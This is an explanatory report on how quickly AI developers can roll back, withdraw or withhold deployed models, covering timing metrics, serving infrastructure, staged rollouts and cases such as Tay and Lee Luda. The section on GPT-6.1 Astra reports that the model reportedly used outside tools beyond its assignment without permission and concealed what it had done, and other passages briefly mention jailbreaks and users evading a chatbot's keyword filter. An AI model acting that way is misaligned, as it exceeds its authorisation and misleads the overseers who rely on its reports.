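# How fast AI developers can roll back or withdraw a deployed model

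## What rolling back or withdrawing a model means, and how its speed is measured

AI developers sometimes have to roll back or withdraw a model that the public is already using. A *rollback* returns a service to an earlier version of the model, its instructions or the software around it. A *withdrawal* removes a model or feature from service, temporarily or permanently. Until the developer finishes either one, people can keep receiving faulty answers.

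Published figures on the speed of rollbacks and withdrawals can measure different periods. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a policy report on how AI companies should respond to emergencies, reports that Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that returning ChatGPT to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 took around 24 hours. The 16 hours run from Tay's launch to its removal, while the 24 hours cover only the last stage of a longer episode, after OpenAI had noticed the fault and decided what to do, so the figures don't show that Microsoft was quicker. Comparing cases requires agreement on what to call each action and when to start and stop timing it.

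### What a deployed model consists of

A model's weights are the learned numbers it uses to turn a user's text into an answer. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, copies a popular model's weights onto many servers, and each copy handles a share of the requests. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe how a request moves through the system they work on at Microsoft. A gateway receives the request through an application programming interface (API), the connection by which one program uses another. A load balancer sends it to a healthy server with spare capacity. There, an inference engine, the program that has loaded the weights, computes the answer. Separate control software holds the settings, such as how to divide traffic among the servers.

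Apps add further layers to the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with a text called the system prompt, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic updates this text periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API. If a developer corrects a fault by editing its app's system prompt, the correction therefore does not reach products that other businesses have built on the same model through the API.

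Filters are another layer. Many are classifiers, smaller models that flag or block certain requests or answers. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, developers first train a model to refuse harmful prompts and may then filter its inputs and outputs after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for such layering, meaning that if one safeguard fails, the others should limit the damage.

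The "model" that users see thus has several parts. Any of them can cause a fault, and the developer can change each one separately. The product's name does not identify a version either. For example, OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year under the same name.

### Mitigation, rollback, withdrawal and retirement

The lightest response is a *mitigation*, a quick partial fix that a developer makes before a rollback or instead of one. The faulty version keeps running, but the fix limits its effects. O'Brien and colleagues list many such measures, including blocking particular users, capping prompts per hour, filtering outputs, reducing how much text the model can take into account, and cutting off its access to tools such as a web browser.

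A rollback goes further by replacing the suspect version with an older one. This works only if the older version still runs and lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw several versions at once if nobody can tell whether the previous model is any safer.

When a developer withdraws a model, it does not replace it with an earlier version, though the company's other models may stay available. A temporary withdrawal ends when the developer restores the model. O'Brien and colleagues also describe a moratorium, under which the model stays off until an independent review approves its return. Under permanent retirement, the model does not return. In the most drastic form of retirement, decommissioning, the developer destroys the model's data or systems. On the first day, users cannot tell a temporary withdrawal from a permanent one, and the developer may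 not yet know which it will be.

Companies also retire models simply because newer ones replace them, and they usually give notice. The length of that notice doesn't indicate how fast the company could act in an emergency.

All these responses depend on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights anyone can download, because restrictions on those models are "largely unenforceable".

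### Withholding a model: GPT-6.1 Astra

Cancelling a model before release is different from withdrawing it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope the user had authorised and the other on reporting the actions it took during a task (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). In internal tests, the model reportedly used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission, and concealed what it had or had not done (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed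 apps*).

OpenAI stopped this model before its public release, so there was no service to roll back and no period of public exposure to measure. Press headlines make this less clear. Ray's describes the model as shelved and Gangwar's as cancelled, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests a postponement. Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) uses "pulls", which journalists also use for products already on sale. Anyone who searched headlines for withdrawals would probably count this model.

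A delay is also different. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety testing of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The model came out in September. Gangwar thought GPT-6.1 Astra might also launch later, in which case its cancellation would turn out to have been a delay.

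A model withheld from release may still be in use, because developers run unreleased models internally. OpenAI deactivated one such model that had played a key role in a cyberattack on another company, according to Fortune (2026).

Withholding a model prevents any public exposure to a fault, but only if tests find the fault before release. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that pre-release tests can find every serious risk, partly because some faults appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with users who try to misuse it. The developer has to deal with those faults after release, when the speed of its response matters.

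### The clock

Five moments mark the course of a fault in a deployed model:

- *Onset*: the faulty behaviour first reaches users.
- *Awareness*: responsible staff at the developer know of the fault.
- *First mitigation*: a partial fix takes effect.
- *Decision*: the developer orders the correction, for example a rollback.
- *Full correction*: the correction has reached all users.

The order can vary. A mitigation may come before the decision to roll back, after it, or not at all.

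An invented example shows the intervals between these moments. A company sends an updated model to all its users at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and the new version gives bad medical advice. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, 30 hours later, staff reading complaints recognise the fault. By 5 p.m. they have added a line to the system prompt that stops most of the bad answers. At 9 p.m. managers order a return to the old version, and at 9 a.m. on Wednesday the last server switches to it.

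| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Onset (hour 0) | Awareness (hour 30) | 30 hours |
| Decision time | Awareness (hour 30) | Decision (hour 36) | 6 hours |
| Execution time | Decision (hour 36) | Full correction (hour 48) | 12 hours |
| Exposure time | Onset (hour 0) | Full correction (hour 48) | 48 hours |

Exposure time is the sum of the other three. The first mitigation, at hour 32, is not counted in the sum because it reduces the harm without ending the exposure. A spokesperson could truthfully say that staff contained the problem within two hours of learning about it, or that they rolled the model back in 12 hours, even though users had the faulty version for 48 hours. Halving the execution time would have reduced the exposure only to 42 hours, because most of the delay occurred before anyone noticed the problem.

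Exposure time also doesn't reflect how many people a fault reaches. Developers often use a staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of users first and then to more. If the update had reached a tenth of the users at hour 0 and the rest at hour 24, and everyone had returned to the old version at hour 48, exposure time would still be 48 hours. But the average user would have had the faulty version for 0.1 × 48 + 0.9 × 24 = 26.4 hours.

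Engineers who keep online services running use similar measures but define them differently. Ranganathan and colleagues measure both time to detect and time to mitigate from onset, so time to mitigate includes the detection lag. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter on site reliability engineering, likewise includes the time to detect in time to mitigate, along with a middle stage and the time to fix. It warns that if teams do not agree on what counts as mitigation, some may stop work before the incident is over. *Incident Metrics*, from the software company GitLab, counts an incident as mitigated once the severe impact has ended, even if the system is still degraded, and as recovered only when everything operates normally.

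For Ranganathan and colleagues, the middle stage is diagnosis, the search for a cause. Problems with a model's behavior add a difficulty that these time measures do not isolate. A server that returns an error message is plainly broken, but staff may disagree about whether a chatbot's new tone is a fault at all. Decision time includes that disagreement, which is a good reason to measure decision time separately.

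### Why the moments are hard to fix

The onset of a fault can be hard to date, even when a release introduced it, because releases can be phased. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the model would go only to businesses at first, so a fault in it would have had one onset for them and a later one for everybody else. Some faults can't be dated by a release. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people find new ways to extend a deployed model, such as connecting it to outside tools, and that these can make it dangerous long after launch. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, exploits a weakness that was there from the first day, but the harmful answers begin when somebody discovers the jailbreak.

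Awareness is harder to date, because people in a company notice a fault at different times. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. If a tester's unease counts as awareness, the detection lag is negative, because the unease came before the launch. The lag can be days if awareness instead means that someone with authority has accepted that there is a fault. This second definition is more useful for timing a response, but it makes a company look faster than it was if its managers ignored warnings.

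Users may also notice a problem before the developer does. In the three months that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, automatic alerts caught 115 of 156 serious incidents before customers reported them, but not the remaining quarter. Most of the 156 incidents were failures that monitoring software is built to recognise. A harmful answer that is prompt and grammatical won't trigger an alert unless someone has built a check for it.

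Public announcements seldom show exactly when the later moments occurred. A developer may announce a rollback as it begins, a day before the last user gets the old version back, or may change the model without notice and explain afterwards. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's confirmation followed a report in the *Wall Street Journal* earlier the same day, so the decision came before both. The date can also depend on the time zone. Ray's article appeared on the evening of 28 September in California, when it was already 29 September in London. Omitting the time zone can cause a large error in timing an event that lasted hours.

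### What each kind of evidence can time

Reporters reconstruct incidents from users' posts and the company's statements. From these they can estimate a minimum exposure time. If the first complaint in the invented example had appeared at hour 5 and the last at hour 44, the fault must have lasted at least 39 hours. They can't set a minimum for detection lag in the same way. The first complaint comes after onset and the company's first statement comes after awareness, so the gap between them may be longer or shorter than the true lag.

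Evidence of when a developer noticed a problem and when it decided to act is inside the company, which makes the developer's own account indispensable. Outsiders can rarely check these accounts, and some are more candid than others. The programmer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first post on the GPT-4o rollback as "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* he welcomed the fuller second account and compared it to a good outage post-mortem, an engineer's report on what went wrong and when. Scholars who write about such cases also depend on what the company and its staff disclose. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* reconstructs the same events from the company's posts and its employees' remarks on X and Reddit. Companies also revise what they publish. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected health-related test results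 in the model's safety document because of a misconfiguration in the original tests.

Outsiders can time a withdrawal without relying on the company. Anyone who sends a service the same request every ten minutes can determine to within ten minutes when it became unavailable. But these requests don't show when staff learned of a problem or ordered the withdrawal.

Outage records contain many more cases, but most are of a different kind. About 74% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined produced the same generic server error, and confidentiality agreements keep the raw data private. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations at Google to show that mean times to recovery or mitigation are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck similarly criticize simple metrics for rare events. Withdrawals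 of AI models are rarer than outages, so an average over a handful of them is even less reliable.

Incident databases compile cases from press reports and can introduce errors. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), OpenAI paused development of the model. Axios had reported only a pause in internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The model was also still unreleased at the time, so the number of entries can't be used as the number of failures in public use.

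Researchers can use statistics and experiments to estimate how much a model must be used before a fault becomes visible, if they know what to look for. Response plans and laws show who should act and by when. For example, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance who has the authority to order a correction. That could shorten decision time considerably, but only records of real incidents can show whether it does.

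## How a model in service is changed, replaced or switched off

How quickly a developer can correct a deployed model depends on which part of the service it has to change. Before a request reaches the model's weights, the app's system prompt is added, a router called the gateway chooses the model and server, and any classifiers check the request. Prompts and routing rules are small files that a company can quickly copy to all its servers, whereas the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes on every server that runs it.

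### Corrections that leave the weights alone

Editing the system prompt is the easiest way to change a model's behaviour. No server has to reload anything, and the new text applies to the next request that includes it. Undoing the change is just as easy if the developer keeps the old text. Anthropic's service for running AI agents numbers each update of an agent's instructions, and customers can return to an earlier version. A prompt can change a model's tone or forbid a topic, but it can't supply knowledge that the weights lack. The model may also follow the new instruction in most conversations and ignore it in others.

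A developer can instead take away something the model uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a customer's administrators have been able to turn off web fetch, the tool Claude uses to read web pages, since 20 October 2026. An ordinary API request that includes the tool then fails with an error. An agent already at work gets an error message instead of the page and can continue its task. Turning off a tool prevents harm done through that tool but does not change anything else the model writes.

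Classifiers block particular kinds of requests or answers, whatever the model would have done with them. Developers can add or omit classifiers without changing the model's other features. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two models have the same specifications, but only Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests. When a classifier declines a request, the customer's program receives a normal response marked as a refusal, either before the answer starts or partway through it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Customers can arrange for another Claude model to answer instead.

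Filters work well for faults with a recognisable subject, such as instructions for writing malware. They work poorly for a change in tone or a drop in accuracy, which can appear in answers about anything. They also block harmless requests. Fable 5's classifiers catch so many biology questions that Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using the model for professional biology research.

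Training a better classifier is unlikely to help in the first hours of an incident, because the developer has to collect examples, train the classifier and test it on harmless requests. The developer then has to deploy it everywhere the model runs, so the slowest platform determines the execution time. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own apps and API on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

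### Why switching off is simpler than replacing

A developer can switch a model off by setting the gateway to reject every request for it. The developer doesn't have to load anything or change the servers right away. Customers' programs get an error message, which is how outsiders could time the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Rejecting requests at the gateway doesn't affect copies of a model that people have downloaded.

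The way a developer shuts down a model affects customers who have arranged a substitute. Anthropic's API switches to another model automatically only when a classifier refuses a request, and it returns overload and server errors directly to the customer. If a developer shut a model down by returning server errors, these customers would get no answer. If it set a classifier to decline every request instead, the API could pass their requests to the substitute. When the substitute is overloaded, the API doesn't try it and the customer gets the refusal.

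Replacing a model is harder because the old version needs servers to take over the new one's work. If the new version occupies the whole fleet, the developer must first free some servers. The servers then have to load the old weights.

After a rollback, the old version must also work with code that customers have changed since the new one launched. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026, its release notes listed five ways in which code written for Sonnet 5 could break. For example, the setting that turns off the model's reasoning before it answers requires a new value in Sonnet 5.5, which no other Claude model accepts. A customer who had adopted the new value and then needed to return to Sonnet 5 would have to change it back, although Anthropic's servers can do this automatically when the return follows a refusal triggered by a classifier.

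A rollback may also affect conversations already in progress. Recent Claude models save their reasoning in blocks, which the customer's program sends back with each new message. Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, can use other models' reasoning, but older models can't use Fable 5.2's. If a conversation moves back to an older model, the API drops the unreadable blocks without an error and the model answers without them, so a long task may go worse even though the rollback itself worked. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the newer model can read its blocks again when the conversation returns to it, if the customer's program has kept the full history.

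Changing models also takes extra computing time. Servers cache the results of processing the earlier part of a conversation to avoid repeating the work at every message, but a model with different weights can't use those results. The serving system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears the cache whenever new weights arrive, and Anthropic says that after a switch of model in its coding agent, the next request involves reprocessing the entire conversation. *TENT* (2026), a paper on moving data between AI servers, reports that at one large provider, typically 90% of what agents' requests needed was in the cache. If that share refers to the amount of text, servers with an empty cache would have to process ten times as much input until it filled again. A fleet with just enough servers for normal traffic could be too small in the minutes after a rollback.

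### How long loading takes

Before a server can answer requests, it has to start the inference engine, read the weights from storage, copy them to its graphics processors (GPUs) and prepare the calculations. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) timed this start-up for several popular models. It took about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), about 160 seconds for models with around 70 billion, and about 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion.

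Starting a model takes much longer than reading its weights at full speed would. A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 700 GB. The faster of the two storage systems Yuan and colleagues used in their tests supplies 50 GB a second, so it could deliver the whole model in 14 seconds. But inference engines do many steps one after another, and they read the weights in pieces too small for the storage to reach its full speed. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the widely used engine vLLM spent 26 seconds starting its processes, 58 seconds setting up the model and loading its weights, and 23 seconds on final preparation.

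Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, found that loading the weights accounted for only 7–10% of vLLM's start-up time. However, their models were small, and in most of their tests the server already had the weights in its main memory. In tests reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 16 GB model was ready in about 11 seconds when its file was still in memory, 138 seconds when the server had to read the file from local storage, and 201 seconds when it had to read it from shared network storage. A developer that keeps the previous weights in memory or on a fast disk in each server can therefore return to them sooner than one that has moved them to a distant archive.

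Engineers have found several ways to shorten start-up. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes a system that reuses preparatory work another server has already done. It cut start-up times for six models from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a method in which a new server copies the weights from a healthy server running the same version. A rollback can use this method only if at least one server is still running the old version, which is a reason to keep a few in reserve.

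The fastest transfers happen during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. The weights change after every round, and the servers that generate the practice answers need the new ones immediately. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports moving the weights of a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds for existing software. Network speed is often not the bottleneck. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the network could have carried 260 GB to a server in 0.7 seconds, but updates took 18.6 seconds on average because the software also had to gather, convert and load the weights.

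Developers can also update a model that is serving live traffic by loading new weights into an engine that is already running, which avoids most of the start-up. The system in *TENT* updated trillion-parameter models this way on 256 GPUs within tens of seconds, without interrupting the service. The technique probably works only when both versions have the same internal structure, which is likely for two updates of one model but less likely for two generations.

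### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 servers, each with its own copy of a 700 GB model, and wants to return them all to the previous version. Current traffic needs 900 servers, so only 100 can be out of service at a time. Each batch takes 10 minutes: 2 to finish answers in progress, 5 to start the old version, as in the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, and 3 for tests. Ten batches take 100 minutes. If the team watches the first batch for half an hour before starting the second, the total is 130 minutes.

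Other choices give very different times. The row for running engines assumes one minute to put in the weights and three for tests.

| Method | Servers changed at once | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Restart in busy hours, 10% of servers spare | 100 | 100 minutes |
| Restart in quiet hours, 50% spare | 500 | 20 minutes |
| Close the service and restart everything | 1,000 | 10 minutes, with no service |
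| Put old weights into running engines, busy hours | 100 | 40 minutes |
| Send traffic to a full second fleet that still runs the old version | None | The time needed to change the routing |

These figures assume that storage can supply data as fast as the servers can read it. If all the servers share one central store that supplies 1,000 GB a second, a batch of 100 needs 70 seconds to read its weights instead of 14, which adds about a minute per batch. If all 1,000 servers read at once, they need 700 seconds, so closing the service to restart everything would take about 21 minutes instead of 10.

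Even the slowest of these methods is far quicker than OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025, which took 24 hours, so loading weights probably doesn't explain why the rollback took that long.

### Staged rollouts and keeping the old version running

Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google's engineers assume every release may contain bugs. Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to new programs or new settings, which can be as small as a system prompt.

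The usual precaution is a staged rollout, in which a new version first handles a small share of the traffic. Google calls this first stage a canary, and its engineers compare it with the rest of the service. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so the failure rate for the whole service is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. Software can make the comparison and halt or reverse the rollout automatically.

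A rollback is easiest at this stage, because 95% of the servers still run the old version and the router only has to send them the remaining traffic. Once the rollout is complete, there may be no servers left running the old version. A developer can keep the old fleet running beside the new one for a few days, but that can require up to twice as many servers. Keeping a small part of the old fleet is cheaper and lets the developer send the most sensitive traffic there while other servers reload. Google points out that without a way to roll back, engineers have to find the defect, fix it and release another version while it is still affecting users. Fixing a fault in a model's weights may require more training.

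For a web service, Google recommends watching error codes and response times, but these wouldn't show that a chatbot had begun to flatter its users. The length of the test is a compromise. A team that releases every day could watch each version for a week only by testing several at once, which Google advises against because their effects may get mixed up.

### Fixed and moving version names

Customers who use a model through an API choose it by name. Some names always refer to the same version, while others are switched to a newer one whenever the developer decides. OpenAI's *chat-latest*, for example, refers to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users. The company updated it on 6 August and 7 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

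Moving names make it easy for a developer to roll back a model. The developer points the name to the older version, and everyone who uses the name gets that version, provided that servers are still running it. A faulty update reaches those customers just as easily, and OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models instead of *chat-latest* for products built on the API. Waiting before moving the name to a new version can reduce the risk. In 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the company typically moved such names within a week of a release, which left some time for problems to appear first among customers who had chosen the new version.

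Fixed model names protect customers from unexpected changes but can slow a correction. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. A corrected version gets a new name, so customers keep using the faulty one until they change their code or Anthropic withdraws it. The promise doesn't cover the router, the classifiers or the rules for choosing each word from the model's predictions, so Anthropic can still add a filter to a model with a fixed name.

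Fixed versions also expire, after which customers can't go back to them. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows six months' notice, from 2 June to 1 December 2026, for a group of older image models.

### Open sessions and long-running agents

A new routing rule applies from the next request. A server that is already generating an answer can finish it or stop, but the user keeps the text already shown. If one of Anthropic's classifiers interrupts a streaming answer and the customer has set up a substitute model, that model continues from the text the first one had written.

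Some conversations stay on a substitute model after the reason for the switch no longer applies. Anthropic's API keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over a conversation and sends later messages straight to that model. In the Claude apps, the conversation stays with the substitute until the user switches back. If a faulty classifier had diverted thousands of conversations, fixing it would not immediately return all of them to the original model.

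Agents are harder to roll back or withdraw because one task may run for hours. In Anthropic's service for agents, a customer can tie a session to one numbered version of the agent's instructions. The customer can change only the session's tools and its connections to tool servers while it is open, according to Anthropic's *Update Session*. Restoring earlier instructions therefore protects new sessions, but sessions that began under the faulty version keep it until they end or somebody stops them. The customer can remove a dangerous tool from an open session, but the change applies only to that session, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. The service also retries automatically after a temporary error, so an agent interrupted by a brief shutdown may resume its task.

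### The OpenAI outage of 11 December 2024

Engineers can lose access to the controls they need to make a repair. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage caused by a new monitoring program rather than a fault in a model. Staff found the cause within minutes but needed more than four hours to restore everything.

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of servers that it manages with software called Kubernetes. Engineers add and remove programs through a cluster's control plane, and its data plane does the work, including running the models. The new program was supposed to collect data about the control planes, but its settings made every server in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane. In the large clusters, thousands of servers did this at once and overwhelmed it.

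The models could have kept running without the control plane, but OpenAI's services depended on it to look up one another's addresses. Saved copies of the addresses kept working for up to 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the rollout continued. A trial the day before had shown no problem because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | Rollout process starts |
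| 2:51–3:20 p.m. | Change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | First customers notice problems; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers begin moving traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | Disruption reaches its peak |
| 4:36 p.m. | First cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | Last cluster recovers |

The alerts came three minutes before customers noticed anything, so almost all of the 4 hours and 22 minutes of disruption was spent carrying out the fix. Engineers had to remove the new program through the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. They regained access by simultaneously shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control planes, and giving the control planes more capacity. Some clusters then stayed impaired because many services tried to download what they needed at once, causing the same kind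 of congestion as in the example of 1,000 servers reading from one store.

Replacing a misbehaving model that afternoon would probably have required the same control planes. The developer might still have been able to reject requests for it if the gateway didn't depend on the affected clusters.

OpenAI said it would create emergency access to the control planes, make its services less dependent on them and introduce all infrastructure changes in stages. It also planned to deliberately release faulty changes to check that its systems would detect and reverse them, and to hold regular drills in which engineers replace an entire cluster.

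## Chatbots and image tools withdrawn after public outcry, 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2024, five organisations withdrew or restricted six AI services after a public outcry over what the services wrote or drew. In each case the servers were working normally. The dates below come from company statements and news reports published at the time.

| Service | Onset | First public complaints | Action | Return |
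|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | 23 March 2016 | Within hours | Offline after about 16 hours | None, apart from an accident on 30 March |
| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab) | 22 or 23 December 2020 | By 8 January 2021 | Suspended 11 or 12 January | New version on 27 October 2022 |
| Galactica demo (Meta) | 15 November 2022 | Within two days | Offline 17 November | None |
| Bing chatbot (Microsoft) | 7 February 2023 | Within about a week | Conversations shortened 17 February | Limits eased from 21 February |
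| Tessa (National Eating Disorders Association) | Unknown, possibly 2022 | 29 May 2023 | Offline 30 May | None |
| Gemini's images of people (Google) | 1 February 2024 | About 20 February | Paused 22 February | From 28 August 2024 |

For every case except Tessa, the table treats the launch as the onset, because a fault present at launch can reach users from then on. The first bad answer may have come later.

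### Tay, March 2016

Tay was an experimental chatbot that answered people on Twitter in the voice of a young American woman. Microsoft's research division and Bing search unit launched it on 23 March 2016. Microsoft had some reason for confidence because, according to PCWorld, 40 million people in China were using its similar chatbot XiaoIce.

Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and insulting people. *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants* (Hernandez, 2016) noted that some of the offensive posts repeated users' words while others seemed to be Tay's own. Many of the users who provoked it came from the forums 4chan and 8chan, according to *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Tay also began raising the same themes with people who had not mentioned them, so blocking the users who started the abuse would not have protected everyone else.

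Tay's targets included the game developer Zoe Quinn, who complained in a post that it had taken only "hours" to ruin the bot. The post, reproduced by Fortune (2016), is dated 24 March and may have appeared after Tay stopped posting, so it does not reliably show when complaints began.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay stopped tweeting shortly after midnight Eastern time, after a cheerful post about needing sleep, Global News reported. It was about 9 p.m. on launch day at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. The Next Web reported that Tay ran for 16 hours, which puts the launch at around 8 a.m. Eastern. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in that time, or about 100 a minute. Each further hour online would have added about 6,000, though many of the tweets were harmless. Deleting the tweets took longer than shutting Tay off, and staff had removed most of them by Thursday afternoon, according to the Los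 Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016).

It is much harder to establish when Microsoft knew about the abuse. A spokesperson told Hernandez that the company became aware of a coordinated effort to abuse Tay within its first 24 hours online. Tay ran for only 16 hours, so this does not narrow down how long detection took. Know Your Meme, a website about internet culture, relies on a single other site for its claim that Microsoft was deleting racist tweets and altering Tay's ability to learn throughout the day. If so, staff spent hours on mitigations before they withdrew the chatbot.

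A magazine profile that Microsoft reposted gives a different impression. It opens with Lili Cheng, who directed the lab that developed Tay, waking up to discover that the chatbot has gone wrong. If that is literally true, a colleague had probably switched Tay off the evening before without consulting her. But the profile also places that morning four days before a speech that Microsoft's chief executive gave on 30 March, which would be two days after Tay went offline, so the scene may have been dramatized.

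Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. He did not explain how the attack worked. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users.

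Tay started posting again five days later, at around 3 a.m. Eastern time on 30 March, according to The Week's *Microsoft's racist chatbot briefly returned to Twitter. It did not go well*. The chatbot got stuck in a loop. Several times a second, it told people to take a rest, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft said it had activated Tay inadvertently during testing, as The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016) reported, and the account became private. A Fortune article (2016) stamped 3:59 a.m. Eastern describes the posts as over, so this second exposure probably lasted less than an hour. It was possible only because the version that staff were repairing still had access to the public account.

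Microsoft presented Tay's withdrawal as a pause, with a banner on the chatbot's page saying it would chat again soon. Microsoft never officially restored it. In December 2016 the company released a successor called Zo, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

### Lee Luda, December 2020 to January 2021

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, suspended its chatbot Lee Luda three days after defending it in public. Luda, called Iruda in some reports, had the persona of a 20-year-old student and chatted with people on Facebook Messenger. Scatter Lab had trained it on about 10 billion messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. More than 750,000 people used Luda in under three weeks, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021).

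Users were posting screenshots of their chats with Luda on an online forum from at least 1 January 2021. By 8 January, posts that treated Luda as a sexual object had caused controversy. Choi reported in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* that Luda had a list of banned words, but users got round it with euphemisms. Other screenshots showed Luda expressing disgust at lesbians.

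Kim Jong-yoon, Scatter Lab's chief executive, answered questions on the company's blog that same Friday. According to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), Kim had expected the controversy and argued that keyword filters could never stop every inappropriate conversation. He planned to use the hostile messages as training material and apply the first results by the end of March. So the company knew of the abuse and meant to keep Luda running for weeks while it improved the chatbot.

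The pressure grew over the weekend. On 9 January Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the internet company Daum, posted a screenshot of Luda's remarks about lesbians and called for a suspension. By Monday some users of Science of Love, the Scatter Lab app that had supplied the training messages, were preparing a lawsuit. Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* reported their claim that Luda had mentioned real names and detailed addresses. The Korea AI Ethics Association also demanded an immediate suspension that Monday, and Scatter Lab announced one in the afternoon.

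The decision took three days, counting from Kim's blog post. The count could also start earlier, during beta testing. Scatter Lab said in its announcement, quoted at length in Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, that it had found hateful expressions during that testing and filtered each one immediately. Staff therefore knew before the launch that Luda could produce such remarks, although they believed they had dealt with the known examples.

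The reports do not establish which complaint was decisive. Scatter Lab could have added more filters against hateful remarks within hours, but a filter would not have addressed the complaint that the company had used private messages without proper consent. The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021) reports that the company announced on Friday 15 January that it would discard Luda's data and algorithms. This decision suggests that privacy was a major concern by then. Regulators later fined the company 103 million won, about $74,000, according to The Korea Herald's *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*.

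Sources differ by a day on when Scatter Lab launched Luda and when it shut the chatbot down. JoongAng Ilbo's *Lee Lu-da 2.0* gives 23 December for the launch and 12 January for the suspension, while a report in the AI Incident Database gives 22 December and 11 January. Vice's *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning to Talk Like a Racist Asshole* (2021) reports that Scatter Lab announced the shutdown on Monday and carried it out on Tuesday, which probably explains the difference in shutdown dates. Exposure time was between 19 and 21 days, depending on the dates chosen.

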